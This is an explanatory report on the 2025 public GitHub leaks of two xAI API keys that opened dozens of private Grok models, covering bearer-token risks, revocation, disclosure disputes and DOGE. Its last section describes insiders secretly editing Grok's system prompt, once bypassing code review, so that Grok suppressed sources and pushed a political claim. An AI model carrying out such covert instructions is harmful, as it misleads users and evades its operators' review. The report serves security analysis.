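# The 2025 leaks of xAI API keys that opened private Grok models

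## API keys, private models and the companies involved

In 2025, two API keys that gave access to private language models at xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, became public on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. An xAI employee posted one, and Marko Elez, an engineer at the US government's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), posted the other. An API (application programming interface) lets one program send requests to another. An API key is a secret string sent with each request so that the service accepts the request and charges it to an account. A language model is a program that produces text in response to text. Developers such as xAI keep most of their models on their own servers and let customers send questions to them over an API. A private model is available only to chosen accounts.

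### xAI, its sister companies and DOGE

Musk and 11 researchers founded xAI in 2023, according to the Wikipedia article *SpaceXAI*. Its main product is Grok, the name of both a chatbot and the models behind it. In March 2025 xAI bought X, the social network that Musk had acquired in 2022, then called Twitter. Musk also ran SpaceX, which builds rockets and satellites, and Tesla, which makes electric cars.

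KrebsOnSecurity (2025), the news site of the security journalist Brian Krebs, reported that some of xAI's private models looked custom made for work with internal data from SpaceX, Tesla and X. SpaceX and Tesla were separate companies from xAI in 2025, so a mistake at xAI could expose something that belonged to another company.

President Trump created DOGE, a government body but not a department in the usual sense, in January 2025 to cut federal spending and staff. Musk led it in its first months. KrebsOnSecurity gathered press reports from that spring on DOGE's use of AI tools. The Washington Post found DOGE officials feeding data from across the Education Department into AI software, and Wired found that DOGE had given a chatbot to 1,500 workers at the General Services Administration. Reuters reported heavy use of Grok in the staff cuts but could not establish exactly how it was used.

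The company called xAI at the time of the 2025 leaks has since changed both owner and name. On February 2, 2026, Musk announced that SpaceX had acquired xAI, with the stated aim of launching data centers into space (Berg, 2026, *Gibson Dunn, Sullivan & Cromwell Lead SpaceX, XAI Merger*). The companies did not disclose the terms (Fortune, 2026). SpaceX made xAI a division in May, and the division took the name SpaceXAI in July (Engadget, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). President Trump then began urging people to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and on October 4 Musk agreed on X to rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI (Reuters, published by KSL as *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI*). The company's developer documentation used the new name within days, although some pages still refer to the "xAI Console".

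### What happens when a program calls a model

A programmer who wants a script to summarise documents with Grok opens an account with xAI, sets up a team (the unit to which xAI attaches access and bills) and creates a key. According to *Accounts and Authorization*, a page of xAI's developer documentation, the company shows the full key only once, when it is created, and a shortened version after that. She therefore has to save the key somewhere her script can read it, and most of the trouble with keys starts at this step.

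When the script runs, it sends xAI's server a message over HTTP, the protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages. The message contains the name of a model, the text of the question and, in a header line, the word "Bearer" followed by the key. The server looks up the key to find the team it belongs to and the user who created it. If the key has been disabled or has expired, the server refuses the request. Otherwise it checks the key's permissions, which specify the types of request the key may make (such as chat or image generation) and the models it may use. A key with no permissions can do nothing. The server also enforces any limit on requests per second or per minute. If the request passes these checks, the server returns the model's answer and xAI charges the team.

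A key's scope is the set of models and actions it can access. The key's creator can restrict it to named models or enter an asterisk instead of a name, which, as xAI's *Using Management API* explains, opens every model available to the team. For an outside customer, an asterisk key opens the models on general sale. If the team also has internal models, the key opens those too, and its appearance doesn't show this.

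Nor does a person who finds a key have to guess what it opens. xAI offers a request, set out in xAI's *Models*, that returns a list of every model available to the key, with each model's creation time and price. One short command is enough to turn an unlabelled string into an inventory. (These pages of documentation date from 2026, and some of the settings may have worked differently in early 2025.)

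*The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard for bearer tokens, defines them as tokens that any holder can use in the same way without proving anything else. The standard was written for OAuth, a system that lets one program act for a user at another service, but its method is general enough for tokens from any source, and xAI's keys are sent in the same header. In a stricter proof-of-possession scheme, the sender shows that it controls a second, cryptographic secret that never leaves its own machine, so a thief cannot use a copy of the message. A bearer credential has no second secret, so anyone who copies the string can send requests as the account's owner, and the server cannot distinguish the two from the key alone. An odd location or a jump in traffic might reveal the misuse, but somebody has to build and watch a separate system to detect it.

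This leaves only scope and lifetime to limit what a thief can do with a stolen bearer credential. Jones and Hardt's standard defines one error code for a request that exceeds a valid token's scope and another for a token that has expired or that the issuer has revoked. The sample token in the standard expires after 3,600 seconds, so a thief could use it for an hour at most. An xAI key expires only if someone sets an expiry date. Otherwise it works until a person or an automatic process disables it.

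### Use, weights and training data

News reports about leaked models run together three losses that differ a great deal in seriousness and in whether the developer can undo them.

Anyone holding a leaked key can send questions to the model and read its answers at the account owner's expense. If the key also gives access to a private model, such as a development version not yet released to the public, the holder can learn what the company is working on before it announces anything. This access ends when the company disables the key.

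Losing a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, is much worse for a developer than leaking an API key. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model themselves, and the developer can't cut them off by closing an account or see their use in its logs. xAI once deliberately released the weights of Grok-1, an early model, under an open licence so that people could experiment with it outside xAI's servers, according to Real Python, a programming tutorial site. An API key normally lets its holder get answers from a model on the company's servers, but not download the weights. SpaceXSI's *API Reference* lists services for ordinary keys including chat, images, video, voice and file storage, but none for downloading a model.

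An API key gives no direct access to a model's training data, but some of that data may appear in the model's answers. Companies often fine-tune a general model by training it further on a particular body of data, which may include their own internal documents. The fine-tuned model can retain facts, names and sometimes whole passages from those documents, and a patient questioner may be able to extract some of them. GitGuardian, a company that searches code for leaked credentials, warned that careful questioning of xAI's private models could have revealed intellectual property of X, Tesla or SpaceX, though it said it could only speculate about what data the models were trained on. How much a stranger could extract depends on the model and its training, and would probably be much less than the full documents. Disabling the key does not remove text that the questioner has already saved.

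### How keys get into public code

Programmers usually manage their code with Git, which records each set of changes as a "commit" and keeps the full history. The folder that Git tracks is called a repository. Programmers "push" new commits by uploading them to a server such as GitHub, where a repository can be private or public.

Keys commonly end up in public repositories in two ways, and one of the xAI keys leaked in each way. In the first, a developer writes the key directly into a script, usually while testing, and then commits the script. In the second, the developer commits a settings file, conventionally named .env, which holds passwords and keys so that they stay out of the code. Using such a file is roughly what xAI recommends, since SpaceXSI's *Security* page tells customers to store keys in environment variables (values supplied to a program when it starts, often from a .env file)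 or in a dedicated secret manager. The file is safe only if its name is on a list called .gitignore, which tells Git to ignore it. If the developer forgets the list and runs the command that adds everything in the folder, the .env file is uploaded with the rest. GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* advises against those catch-all commands for this reason.

Neither route involves a break-in or any intention to harm the company. An insider is anyone with authorised access to an organisation's systems, whether that person acts carelessly or on purpose. This wide definition suits these cases because a bearer credential opens the same models whether its owner sold it or forgot about it. KrebsOnSecurity described the DOGE engineer's leak as inadvertent. A contractor or government official who is not on the company's payroll is also an insider for as long as their key works. Screening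 staff for loyalty does little about careless insiders, while giving keys a narrow scope or a short expiry limits the damage from both careless and malicious ones.

### Deletion and revocation

Deleting a leaked key in a new commit does very little, because the old commit still contains it and anyone can step back through the history. Even if the developer rewrites the history or deletes the whole repository, the key may survive in clones (copies on other people's computers) and in forks (copies under other GitHub accounts). After a rewrite, GitHub may keep a cached page of the old commit, which anyone with the commit's identifying number can open. Rewriting can also draw attention to the key. GitHub warns that people with an older clone will see that the history no longer matches theirs and can use the difference to find what was removed.

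Strangers may well have the key by then anyway. GitHub publishes a live feed of public commits, and GitGuardian points out that people watch it for secrets, so when a key leaks, it is prudent to assume that somebody has it.

Deleting a leaked key from GitHub does not disable it, because whether the key works depends on a record on xAI's servers. Revoking the key means disabling or deleting it at the service that issued it, which stops every copy from working. GitHub's guide therefore lists revocation first and says it may be the only step needed, since a revoked key left in an old commit no longer gives access. GitGuardian estimates that revocation takes about three minutes. It recommends cleaning up the Git history next and then reading the logs, because revocation stops future requests but does not show who made earlier ones.

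### Tools that look for leaked keys

Secret scanning automatically searches code for keys and passwords, and GitHub runs it free on public repositories. Push protection blocks an upload that contains a recognised secret before it reaches the repository, according to GitHub's *What is push protection?* GitHub also sends partner alerts to companies whose keys have leaked, and the companies can then disable those keys. To recognise the keys of particular services, GitHub compares the text with a list of known formats. GitHub's *Supported secret scanning patterns* shows that a format can have one of these protections and lack another.

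GitGuardian, which is independent of GitHub, sells detection tools to businesses and continuously scans public GitHub repositories. When it finds a secret, it automatically emails the author of the commit, a free service it has run since 2017 as the Good Samaritan Program. A partner alert goes to the company that can revoke the key, but GitGuardian's email goes to the person who leaked it, and the key stays live if that person misses or ignores the message.

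## The first leak: an xAI employee's key, March to April 2025

On March 2, 2025, GitGuardian's scanner found an xAI key in a public GitHub repository and emailed the xAI programmer who had put it there. The key gave access to at least 60 private and fine-tuned Grok models, and it still worked on April 30, when GitGuardian wrote to the company directly.

Almost everything public about the case comes from two accounts. Brian Krebs broke the story on KrebsOnSecurity on May 1, and GitGuardian security researcher Gaetan Ferry later gave his company's account in *xAI Secret Leak*. The two agree on the order of events, but they are not independent sources on what the key gave access to, because Krebs got that information from GitGuardian. Philippe Caturegli of the security consultancy Seralys found the key separately and also spoke to Krebs.

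Times in this table are for the US East Coast.

| Date (2025) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| March 2 | GitGuardian's scanner finds the key and emails the committer | GitGuardian, KrebsOnSecurity |
| About two months later, exact day unknown | Caturegli posts on LinkedIn that he has found the key, and tags GitGuardian | GitGuardian, KrebsOnSecurity |
| April 30, 11 a.m. | GitGuardian emails xAI | GitGuardian |
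| April 30, about 11 p.m. | xAI replies, asking GitGuardian to file the report with its bug bounty programme | GitGuardian |
| A few hours after that | The repository disappears from GitHub | GitGuardian, KrebsOnSecurity |
| Around the same time | The key stops working | GitGuardian |
| May 1 | Krebs publishes his story | KrebsOnSecurity |

### From the first alert to the fix

The employee had uploaded the key in a .env file along with the code. GitGuardian's email to the committer was one of hundreds its system sent to developers at about that time, and GitGuardian did nothing further. Git records an email address with every commit, and the address on this one was at x.ai. A person reading the alert would probably have guessed that the key belonged to someone on xAI's staff and told the company, but no person read it, and the email went only to the committer.

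It is unknown what the employee did with the email, but it seems most likely that they missed or ignored it. In a separate post on its disclosure work, GitGuardian says these messages tend to fail because the recipient deletes the key from GitHub without revoking it, has left the company, or is a contractor who doesn't know what to do. Those explanations don't fit here, because the key stayed in the repository and Krebs described its owner as a current member of xAI's technical staff.

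Caturegli's LinkedIn post brought the case back to GitGuardian's attention. GitGuardian checked the key, found that it still worked and looked at what it could access. So Caturegli had announced the leak while the key was live. Neither account covers whether he had warned xAI first, or whether his post included enough detail for a reader to find the repository.

From March 2 to April 30 is 59 days, but the key was probably exposed for slightly longer. GitGuardian gave the date of its alert, not of the commit, though the gap is likely to be small because its scanner runs continuously. The key also still worked at least 12 hours after GitGuardian's email, which puts its revocation in the early hours of May 1 on the East Coast. For nearly all of the exposure, the only person at xAI who had received a warning was the employee who leaked the key. The key was revoked less than a day after GitGuardian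 told the company.

At this stage, GitHub did not yet check whether leaked xAI keys still worked. It added that check on July 22, according to *Secret scanning adds validity checks for over 40 secret detectors* (2025).

GitGuardian's email may not have prompted the fix. Caturegli's post was already public, and Krebs asked both xAI and the employee for comment before he published, so several warnings reached xAI people at around the same time. GitGuardian's 2026 post about the case, *Your Secrets Need a VDP, Not Just a Bug Bounty*, credits xAI's corporate team with fixing the problem in the background. That is a reasonable guess, but xAI never told GitGuardian who had done what. The repository belonged to the employee, who may have deleted it.

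Krebs reported that the repository had been removed but not whether the key had been disabled, and a reader asked about this in the comments. Ferry's later account is the only evidence that xAI revoked the key.

Caturegli told KrebsOnSecurity that the long exposure pointed to "weak key management and insufficient internal monitoring". He was judging from outside xAI, and the timeline only partly supports him. For two months, no process at xAI found and disabled the key, which either had no expiry date or had one set more than two months ahead. The timeline doesn't show whether xAI searched public GitHub for its own keys and missed this one, or didn't search at all.

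### What the key opened

In an email to xAI that Krebs quoted, GitGuardian named five models. One, grok-2-1212, was already on public sale. GitGuardian described grok-2.5V as apparently unreleased, research-grok-2p5v-1018 as a development model, and tweet-rejector and grok-spacex-2024-11-04 as private.

These labels seem to be based largely on the models' names, which partly support them. "2p5v" looks like 2.5V written without the dot, and "1018" looks like a date, October 18, in the same style as the public model's "1212". If so, the unreleased model and the development model may be two stages of one project. The name tweet-rejector suggests a filter for posts on X, though GitGuardian didn't say what the model did. The SpaceX model has a full date in its name, November 4, 2024, so it was probably about four months old when the key leaked.

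KrebsOnSecurity reported the figure of at least 60 models and attributed it to GitGuardian. Ferry's account gives no total, and neither he nor Krebs published the whole list. Some of the 60 could be versions of the same model if xAI gave each dated version its own name, as these examples suggest.

GitGuardian could have learned all this without querying any of the models. It presumably used xAI's request for listing the models a key can access. The list would have come from xAI's own server, so the evidence for access is fairly strong. But a list wouldn't show whether each of the 60 models would have answered a question, and nobody who has spoken publicly tried asking them.

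Krebs's story also discussed DOGE's use of AI tools, but Caturegli told Krebs there was no sign that the key gave access to federal data or to data about users.

### Whether the models contained SpaceX and Tesla data

Some of the exposed models may have been trained on internal data from Musk's other companies. Eric Fourrier of GitGuardian told KrebsOnSecurity that xAI appeared to have fine-tuned some of them on SpaceX data and others on Tesla data. Caturegli thought xAI had probably trained the private models on proprietary data, and he named xAI, Twitter and SpaceX, but not Tesla, as the companies whose development work might leak out.

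One of the five published model names refers to SpaceX, but none refers to Tesla. Fourrier must have based the Tesla part of the claim on something in the rest of the list or on a hunch, so it is much harder for an outsider to assess.

Even a clear name is better evidence of a model's purpose than of its training data. xAI might have called a model grok-spacex because SpaceX staff used it, or because xAI had trained it on SpaceX's public documents or on confidential engineering files. A stranger with the key would have had much to steal from the model only if xAI had trained it on the confidential files.

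A few questions to the model might have told these possibilities apart, but GitGuardian chose not to ask them. Once it had the list of models, it stopped investigating and contacted the company. Under the rule GitGuardian describes in its 2026 post, a finder may check that a credential is valid, see what it opens and record its level of privilege, but shouldn't read production data or change anything. Listing the models is well within that rule, but questioning a model that might recite SpaceX's internal documents probably isn't. GitGuardian was right to stop, though as a result nobody outside the company knows what the models contained.

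The hedges disappeared as the story was repeated. Krebs wrote that the models "appear to have been custom made", but his headline called them "Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs". Later that month the cloud security company Wiz added the leak to its public incident database. Its entry, *xAI leaked API key* (2025), states as fact that the models were fine-tuned on sensitive data from SpaceX, Tesla and Twitter, and cites only Krebs's story. Wiz's claim therefore rests on Fourrier's impression of a list of names, with the word "sensitive" added later.

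### The dispute over how to report it

GitGuardian's complaints concern what happened when it tried to report the key, not the leak itself. Ferry wrote that secrets leak at every company and that nobody could fault xAI or its developers for that, though he would have expected more care from a big company that holds so much customer data. GitGuardian sells tools for finding leaked secrets, so it has a commercial reason to call the problem universal.

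GitGuardian first struggled to find where to report the leak. Many organisations publish a file called security.txt at a fixed place on their website, with an address for security reports and an expiry date. *RFC 9116*, by Foudil and Shafranovich, defined the format because researchers who find a flaw often can't find a proper channel for reporting it and may give up. xAI's main website had no such file. The one at x.com had expired in January 2024 and pointed to an old Twitter page on HackerOne, a platform for bug bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws. GitGuardian also found a security page on xAI's site, but it was mostly about protecting users' data. After what Ferry called a few unnecessary hours, GitGuardian settled on xAI's safety mailbox.

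GitGuardian called security.txt an industry standard that xAI was failing to follow, which is a little strong because the specification is informational and not on the formal internet standards track. A few hours is also a small part of a 59-day exposure. The missing file matters more for other people who find leaks, since they may give up sooner than a company that reports them regularly.

xAI replied 12 hours after the email, asking GitGuardian to resubmit the report through the HackerOne programme so that xAI could analyse it and give proper credit. GitGuardian, which wanted neither credit nor money, objected that reports filed there have to wait for HackerOne's staff to sort them and pass them on, which can take hours or days while the key stays live.

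There is some outside support for this complaint. The website Cloudaware tried to tell X about the expired file and found that X's programme accepted reports only from people who already had a reputation score on HackerOne. To be eligible for a reward, a reporter must also not go public before X has closed the report, and on this occasion the story was in the press the next day.

But GitGuardian's position has changed. An earlier guide on handling such reports accepts delegating everything to a bug bounty platform as one arrangement, provided that outsiders can easily find it. The 2026 post says a bounty programme should never replace a vulnerability disclosure policy (VDP), a public set of rules under which anyone can report a flaw. The post cites xAI as a case where the programme had expired and the channel was "effectively nonexistent". Ferry's original account doesn't support this. The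 expired item was the file at x.com, and he had found a current HackerOne programme that seemed to cover xAI but avoided it because of bad experiences with other programmes.

The delay that GitGuardian feared didn't happen either, because the key was dead within hours and GitGuardian never filed the second report.

GitGuardian's remaining complaint, that xAI fixed the problem without telling it, is more convincing. Ferry could have spent the evening filling in a bounty report, only to hear that the issue was invalid because the key no longer worked. GitGuardian could check the key itself, but a finder without its tools could not have known whether to keep pressing xAI.

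xAI's reply was curt, but it came in half a day and a fix followed soon afterwards, which compares well with other companies' responses. Over roughly the same period, GitGuardian reported leaks to 24 companies. Fifteen fixed the problem, four were still investigating, and five large organisations never answered. An oil company left a disclosure email unanswered and fixed its leak several months later.

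xAI was also far from the worst of the AI companies in having somewhere to send a report. Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the reporting channels of 264 AI vendors, checking security.txt files, bounty platforms and search results much as Ferry had done by hand. They found no public channel at all for 36% of the vendors. Among companies that supply models, the group to which xAI belongs, the figure was only 8%. A bounty programme of uncertain scope, borrowed from a sister company, put xAI ahead of many small AI firms and somewhere towards the back of its own group.

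xAI has since repaired the part of this that was easiest to repair. Its website gained a security.txt file from xAI with an expiry date of June 7, 2026. Organisations commonly set these files to run for a year, so someone probably wrote it around June 2025, a month or so after the leak. Whether GitGuardian's complaint prompted it is unknown. The file gives a dedicated address for vulnerabilities alongside the HackerOne programme, and SpaceXSI's *Trust & Security* page now offers the same two routes. It reserves the safety mailbox for problems with the models' behaviour, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules). By that division of labour, GitGuardian's report had gone to the wrong team, which may be part of the reason for the odd reply.

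The file doesn't list leaked keys among its excluded findings, whereas some programmes GitGuardian has come across refuse them outright. But it requires every report to demonstrate a security impact before xAI will consider a reward. For a key to a private model, the obvious way to do this is to prompt the model and show its output, and GitGuardian had stopped short of doing that.

### Misuse and xAI's silence

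Nobody has publicly reported any misuse of the key. Krebs and Ferry describe none, and Wiz's entry lists the incident's impact as responsible disclosure, meaning that someone who found the key reported it privately to the company.

This is weak evidence that no misuse took place. A person who copied the key in March and spent a few evenings questioning tweet-rejector would have left traces in xAI's records, but none that GitGuardian or Krebs could see. GitGuardian's *X AI API Key* reference page notes that an account holder can check a key's activity in xAI's usage explorer, so this check was possible at least by the time the page was written. SpaceXSI now keeps security logs for 180 days. If xAI did the same in 2025, its logs on May 1 would have covered the whole exposure.

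xAI has never said whether it looked. It did not respond to Krebs's request for comment, and neither did the employee. Its one known communication about the leak is the short email telling GitGuardian to use HackerOne, and when GitGuardian returned to the case in 2026 it still had no other word from the company to report.

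## The second leak: a DOGE engineer's key, July 2025

On July 13, 2025, Marko Elez, a 25-year-old engineer at DOGE, committed a script, agent.py, that contained an xAI key to a public GitHub repository. The key gave access to at least 52 of xAI's models. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) published the story the next day. By then the repository was gone, but the key still worked.

xAI had disabled the first key about ten weeks earlier. GitGuardian wrote a long account of that case, but nearly everything public about Elez's key comes from Krebs's one article. Krebs got the technical details from Philippe Caturegli, the consultant who had also found the first key.

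### Removal without revocation

GitGuardian's scanner detected the key first. The company usually emails the committer, but Krebs did not report what happened to that email. Caturegli then emailed Elez personally, and the repository came down within a day. In the spring, an automatic alert had no visible effect for two months, though Elez had more reason than most to react because the press had been following him since February.

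Krebs did not say what the script did, but its name suggests an agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks as well as answer questions. A .gitignore entry would have kept the first key's .env file off GitHub, but it would not have helped Elez, because his key was in the script itself.

On July 14 Caturegli told Krebs that the key still worked. Anyone who had copied the script on Sunday could still use the key, and Krebs's readers now knew it was active.

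The July leak is weaker evidence against xAI than the two months in the spring. Krebs asked Elez for comment, but his article doesn't mention contacting xAI, and there is no evidence that anyone warned the company before the story appeared. xAI would have had to find the key itself, or hear about it from Elez or GitHub, within about a day. GitHub did not start checking whether leaked xAI keys still worked until nine days after the commit.

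Elez may not have been able to revoke the key. Its creator could presumably disable it in xAI's console, but only with a working login to the team it belonged to. If Elez had lost that login, he could only delete the repository or ask xAI for help.

No revocation date is public, nor is any statement about the leak from xAI, DOGE or Congress. Elez did not answer Krebs, and KrebsOnSecurity had listed no further story about xAI by August 2026. DOGE closed on July 4, 2026, so a reply from it is now unlikely. xAI probably did not leave the key active after the press reported that it worked, but the public record shows only that the key was exposed for at least about a day. Nobody has reported any misuse, and as with the first key, only xAI's logs could show whether any occurred.

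### The newest model was already on sale

Krebs named only the newest of the 52 models, grok-4-0709, which xAI had created on July 9. Caturegli probably got the count and the date from the request that lists the models a key can use. xAI's list currently puts a model's alternative names inside that model's entry, so if the list worked the same way in 2025 and Caturegli counted entries, alternative names did not inflate his total.

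The newest model on Elez's key, then four days old, was almost certainly the Grok 4 already on general sale, because the dates and prices match. Krebs added to the impression that it was secret by noting that the Grok chatbot, when asked, said it was using Grok 3. But xAI had released Grok 4 on July 9, both through the API and on its website, according to xAI's *Release Notes*. The programmer Simon Willison tested it the next day through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many developers' models. In *Grok 4*, Willison (2025) gave the price as $3 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $15 per million that it wrote. xAI lists the same prices on its public page for grok-4-0709, along with sample code for calling the model by that name.

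The chatbot's answer doesn't contradict this. Consumers needed a paid subscription to use Grok 4, so the free version may still have run on Grok 3. Chatbots are also unreliable about their own version numbers.

The total of 52 models is better evidence that the key opened private ones. A table in AI SDK's *xAI Grok Provider*, a documentation page for a programming toolkit, lists eight Grok chat models from before Grok 4. Grok 4 and the image generator that xAI released in March make ten. The table covers only popular models, so xAI was probably selling more than that. Even if it was selling 20, about 30 of the 52 would have been private.

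Caturegli did not publish the list of models, and what they were is unknown. Some may have been old versions or short-lived tests. They could have included the models linked to SpaceX and Tesla that made news in May, but Krebs did not report that in his July article. There is therefore even less evidence that the second key exposed those companies' secrets than that the first did.

Later coverage was less precise about this. Krebs had used the word "private" for the key, but Tom's Guide's *A leaked xAI security key could put your data at risk* described all 52 models as private, and CPO Magazine described them as in development.

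### Elez's work for Musk and for the government

Before DOGE, Elez had worked only for Musk's companies, apart from a student internship at Amazon. He studied computer science at Rutgers University and joined SpaceX full time in October 2020, while still a student, according to a résumé that the Labor Department released in May 2025. At SpaceX he worked on stored flight data, manufacturing software for the Starship rocket, and the system that updates the software on Starlink satellites. He later moved to X. Business Insider reported in February 2025 that he had also worked for xAI, which is relevant to where his key came from.

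DOGE placed him at the Treasury, where officials gave him administrator-level access to two systems that handle federal payments. The Treasury at first said he could only read the data. On February 11 it acknowledged in court that he had also had permission to make changes, and said it had granted this by mistake. The government said he never used that permission.

The Treasury cut off his access on February 5. He resigned the next day, after the Wall Street Journal linked him to a deleted social media account that had posted racist remarks and supported eugenics. Vice President Vance asked for his return, President Trump agreed, and Musk reinstated him. He then worked at several agencies.

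| Agency | Position or access | Date (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Two federal payment systems | Until February 5 |
| Social Security Administration | Staff position, with access to databases | From February |
| Health and Human Services | Sensitive systems | From March 5 |
| Labor | Sensitive systems, and a job-training programme for former prisoners | March and April |
| Homeland Security | Positions at the border and immigration enforcement agencies | April |
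| Justice | The immigration courts' case system, which holds names, addresses and past testimony | April |

Some entries are better supported than others. The access at Health and Human Services comes from court filings reported by Fortune (2025), while several others rest on press reports that he held a position, which do not establish what he could open. Krebs's opening sentence lists the Treasury among the departments that had granted Elez access to databases, but does not mention that the Treasury had ended his access five months before the leak. It is also unclear how much of his other access he still had in July.

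No source ties the leaked key to government data, and Tom's Guide's warning about national security goes well beyond the evidence. The key identified an account at xAI, and the agencies' databases had their own logins. Caturegli said in May that he saw no sign of access to federal data, but he was talking about the first key, and nobody has made a similar statement about Elez's. According to xAI's release notes, customers could not upload files to its document collections until August 2025 or use its general file storage until November. Unless Elez's account had early access to such services, a stranger with his key in July would have found no stored documents to open.

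Caturegli drew a broader conclusion, that a developer who can't keep a key private may be just as careless with government records. One bad commit is weak evidence for that, because many otherwise careful programmers have made the same mistake. Elez's record at the Treasury is more direct evidence. According to a court filing, he violated the department's policy by emailing other members of the administration an unencrypted spreadsheet of personal information, which contained a name (of a person or an organisation), a type of transaction and an amount of money.

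Elez had also published code before. In April, KrebsOnSecurity (2025) followed up a whistleblower's complaint that DOGE had taken sensitive case files from the National Labor Relations Board, the agency that oversees union elections and labour disputes. Accounts set up for DOGE there had downloaded three code packages from GitHub, and one closely resembled a program that Elez had published in January. The resemblance doesn't prove that Elez worked at the board. Regularly publishing code gives a programmer more chances to upload a key by accident.

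### Whose account it was

Neither Elez nor xAI has said whose account the key belonged to, and Krebs did not report it. xAI could find out quickly, since its server can trace a key to the user who created it. The account is very unlikely to have been an ordinary customer's, because a customer's key would have given access only to the models on general sale.

Elez may still have had a staff account at xAI. If so, the company was letting a government employee use dozens of its internal models, and he was authorized to have the key he leaked. The security failure would then resemble the spring leak, in which a careless employee had a key with very broad access. Elez would also have had a continuing tie to a company selling to the government. On the day Krebs's story appeared, xAI announced that the Defense Department would use Grok under a contract worth up to $200 million, though no source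 connects Elez to that contract.

If the key came from a job that Elez had left, xAI had failed to disable it when he went. He was at the Treasury by early February, so the key might have kept working for five months or more after he left. A key from before his time at DOGE could open grok-4-0709, created on July 9, only if its access grew as xAI added models, as happens with a key that lists an asterisk instead of named models. That would make the failure worse, because a former employee would have had access to each new model as it came out. Of all the explanations, this would reflect worst on xAI, because a company can disable a departing employee's keys on the last day without waiting for anyone to notice a leak.

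A third party might also have been paying for the account. Reuters had reported that the DOGE team used Grok heavily, so xAI could have set up access for DOGE or for an agency. In that case, a stranger with the key could have run up charges on a government account. Agency staff might also have sent official records to xAI through the same account, although the leaked key would not by itself have let a stranger read those earlier requests. The weakness of this explanation is that a government office would have had little use for some 30 private models, and xAI would have had little reason to offer them.

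The number of models therefore suggests a staff account, either current or left over from an earlier job. The first key, which belonged to an xAI employee at the time, opened at least 60 models, and xAI could have retired some old versions before the second key opened 52. Elez reportedly worked at xAI, which also suggests a staff account. But these facts would fit equally well if an xAI employee had lent Elez a key.

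Caturegli told Krebs that repeated leaks were "a sign of deeper negligence and a broken security culture". If Elez had a staff account or an old one, that criticism applies to xAI, which gave very wide access to two people who both put their keys on GitHub. If an agency held the account, DOGE shares the blame. Whoever Elez was working for, xAI is open to criticism for issuing a key that gave access to at least 52 models.

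### The dispute over the first leaker's employer

Krebs gave conflicting accounts of who leaked the first key. In May he described the person as a 28-year-old member of xAI's technical staff. In July he wrote that "another DOGE employee" had published an xAI key in the spring, before Elez did.

The May version is much better supported. Krebs wrote it while reporting the case, and he had tried to contact the employee. GitGuardian (2025) separately found that the commit carried an x.ai email address. Git lets users enter any address, so this is weak evidence on its own, but it fits Krebs's description. The July sentence recaps the May story in one line and adds no evidence about the person.

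Both could be true if the employee had also worked for DOGE, as other people from Musk's companies did. But nobody has reported that, and a mistake is more likely. The May article discussed the leak and then DOGE's use of AI tools, so someone summarising it later could easily have confused the two.

The slip matters because two leaks by DOGE workers would mainly reflect on how DOGE recruited and supervised its engineers. But an xAI employee was responsible for the first leak, which calls the company's own staff practices into question.

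In the comparison below, times run from GitGuardian's alert for the first leak and from Elez's commit for the second.

| | First leak | Second leak |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | A member of xAI's technical staff | Marko Elez, a DOGE engineer reported to have worked for xAI |
| File | A .env settings file | agent.py, a script |
| Models | At least 60 | At least 52 |
| Models named publicly | Five, including one on general sale | One, on general sale |
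| Who noticed | GitGuardian's scanner, then Caturegli | GitGuardian's scanner, then Caturegli |
| Who received a direct warning | The employee on March 2, xAI on April 30 | Elez; no known warning to xAI before publication |
| Time to removal of the repository | About 60 days | About a day at most |
| Time to revocation | About 60 days | Unknown; the key still worked the next day |

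## Other xAI incidents involving one employee or an accidental exposure

xAI gave its staff API keys that opened dozens of models, and several other public cases help to judge whether it was careful in other areas. In 2025 it blamed individuals for two changes to Grok's system prompt and sued a former engineer over copied files. In 2026 outsiders found that two xAI products, both named Grok Build, were collecting or exposing data that many users probably thought was private.

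### Changes to Grok's system prompt

A system prompt is the instructions that a developer puts before every conversation with a chatbot. Editing it takes minutes, needs no retraining and changes the answers for every user at once, so it matters who can make edits and who checks them.

On February 23, 2025, users who asked Grok 3 who spread the most misinformation on X saw an instruction in its displayed reasoning to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder who led engineering, wrote on X that an employee who had come from OpenAI had added the line without asking anyone, thinking it would help. He said that xAI removed it as soon as users pointed it out and that Musk had not been involved. xAI didn't say when the edit was made, but Grok 3 had come out on February 17, so the line was in its prompt for six days at most.

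Babuschkin didn't name any review step the employee had skipped or promise new controls. He argued that the system had worked because xAI lets people read its prompts and users had caught the mistake. That defence is weak, since users can only catch an edit after it goes live, and they caught this one because Grok repeated it in its reasoning. An instruction with subtler effects could have lasted much longer. In February, by Babuschkin's account, someone still new to the company could rewrite the chatbot's instructions alone, which shows that review was weak and access was broad.

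The May change was more conspicuous. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, by xAI's account, someone altered the prompt of the Grok bot that answers users on X. The bot began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to questions about baseball and other unrelated subjects. The replies stopped within the day. The next evening xAI said the change was unauthorised and had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It also said that whoever made the change had bypassed the company's code review for prompts. In code review, a second programmer reads and approves a change before it takes effect.

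xAI did not identify the person or explain how they had avoided the review. It promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, to add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review, and to set up a round-the-clock team to deal with bad answers that its automatic systems missed. Outsiders can check only the promise about GitHub, where SpaceXAI still lists a public repository of prompts for the chat assistant and the X bot. The repository contains the text that xAI chose to upload, and an outsider can't confirm that the live bot runs on the same text.

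A two-person rule, under which a second person must approve a sensitive action before it takes effect, would have stopped both edits if nobody could bypass it. xAI seems to have had a review process by May that one person could evade. It is unclear whether the company already had one in February, but if it did, staff could ignore it then too.

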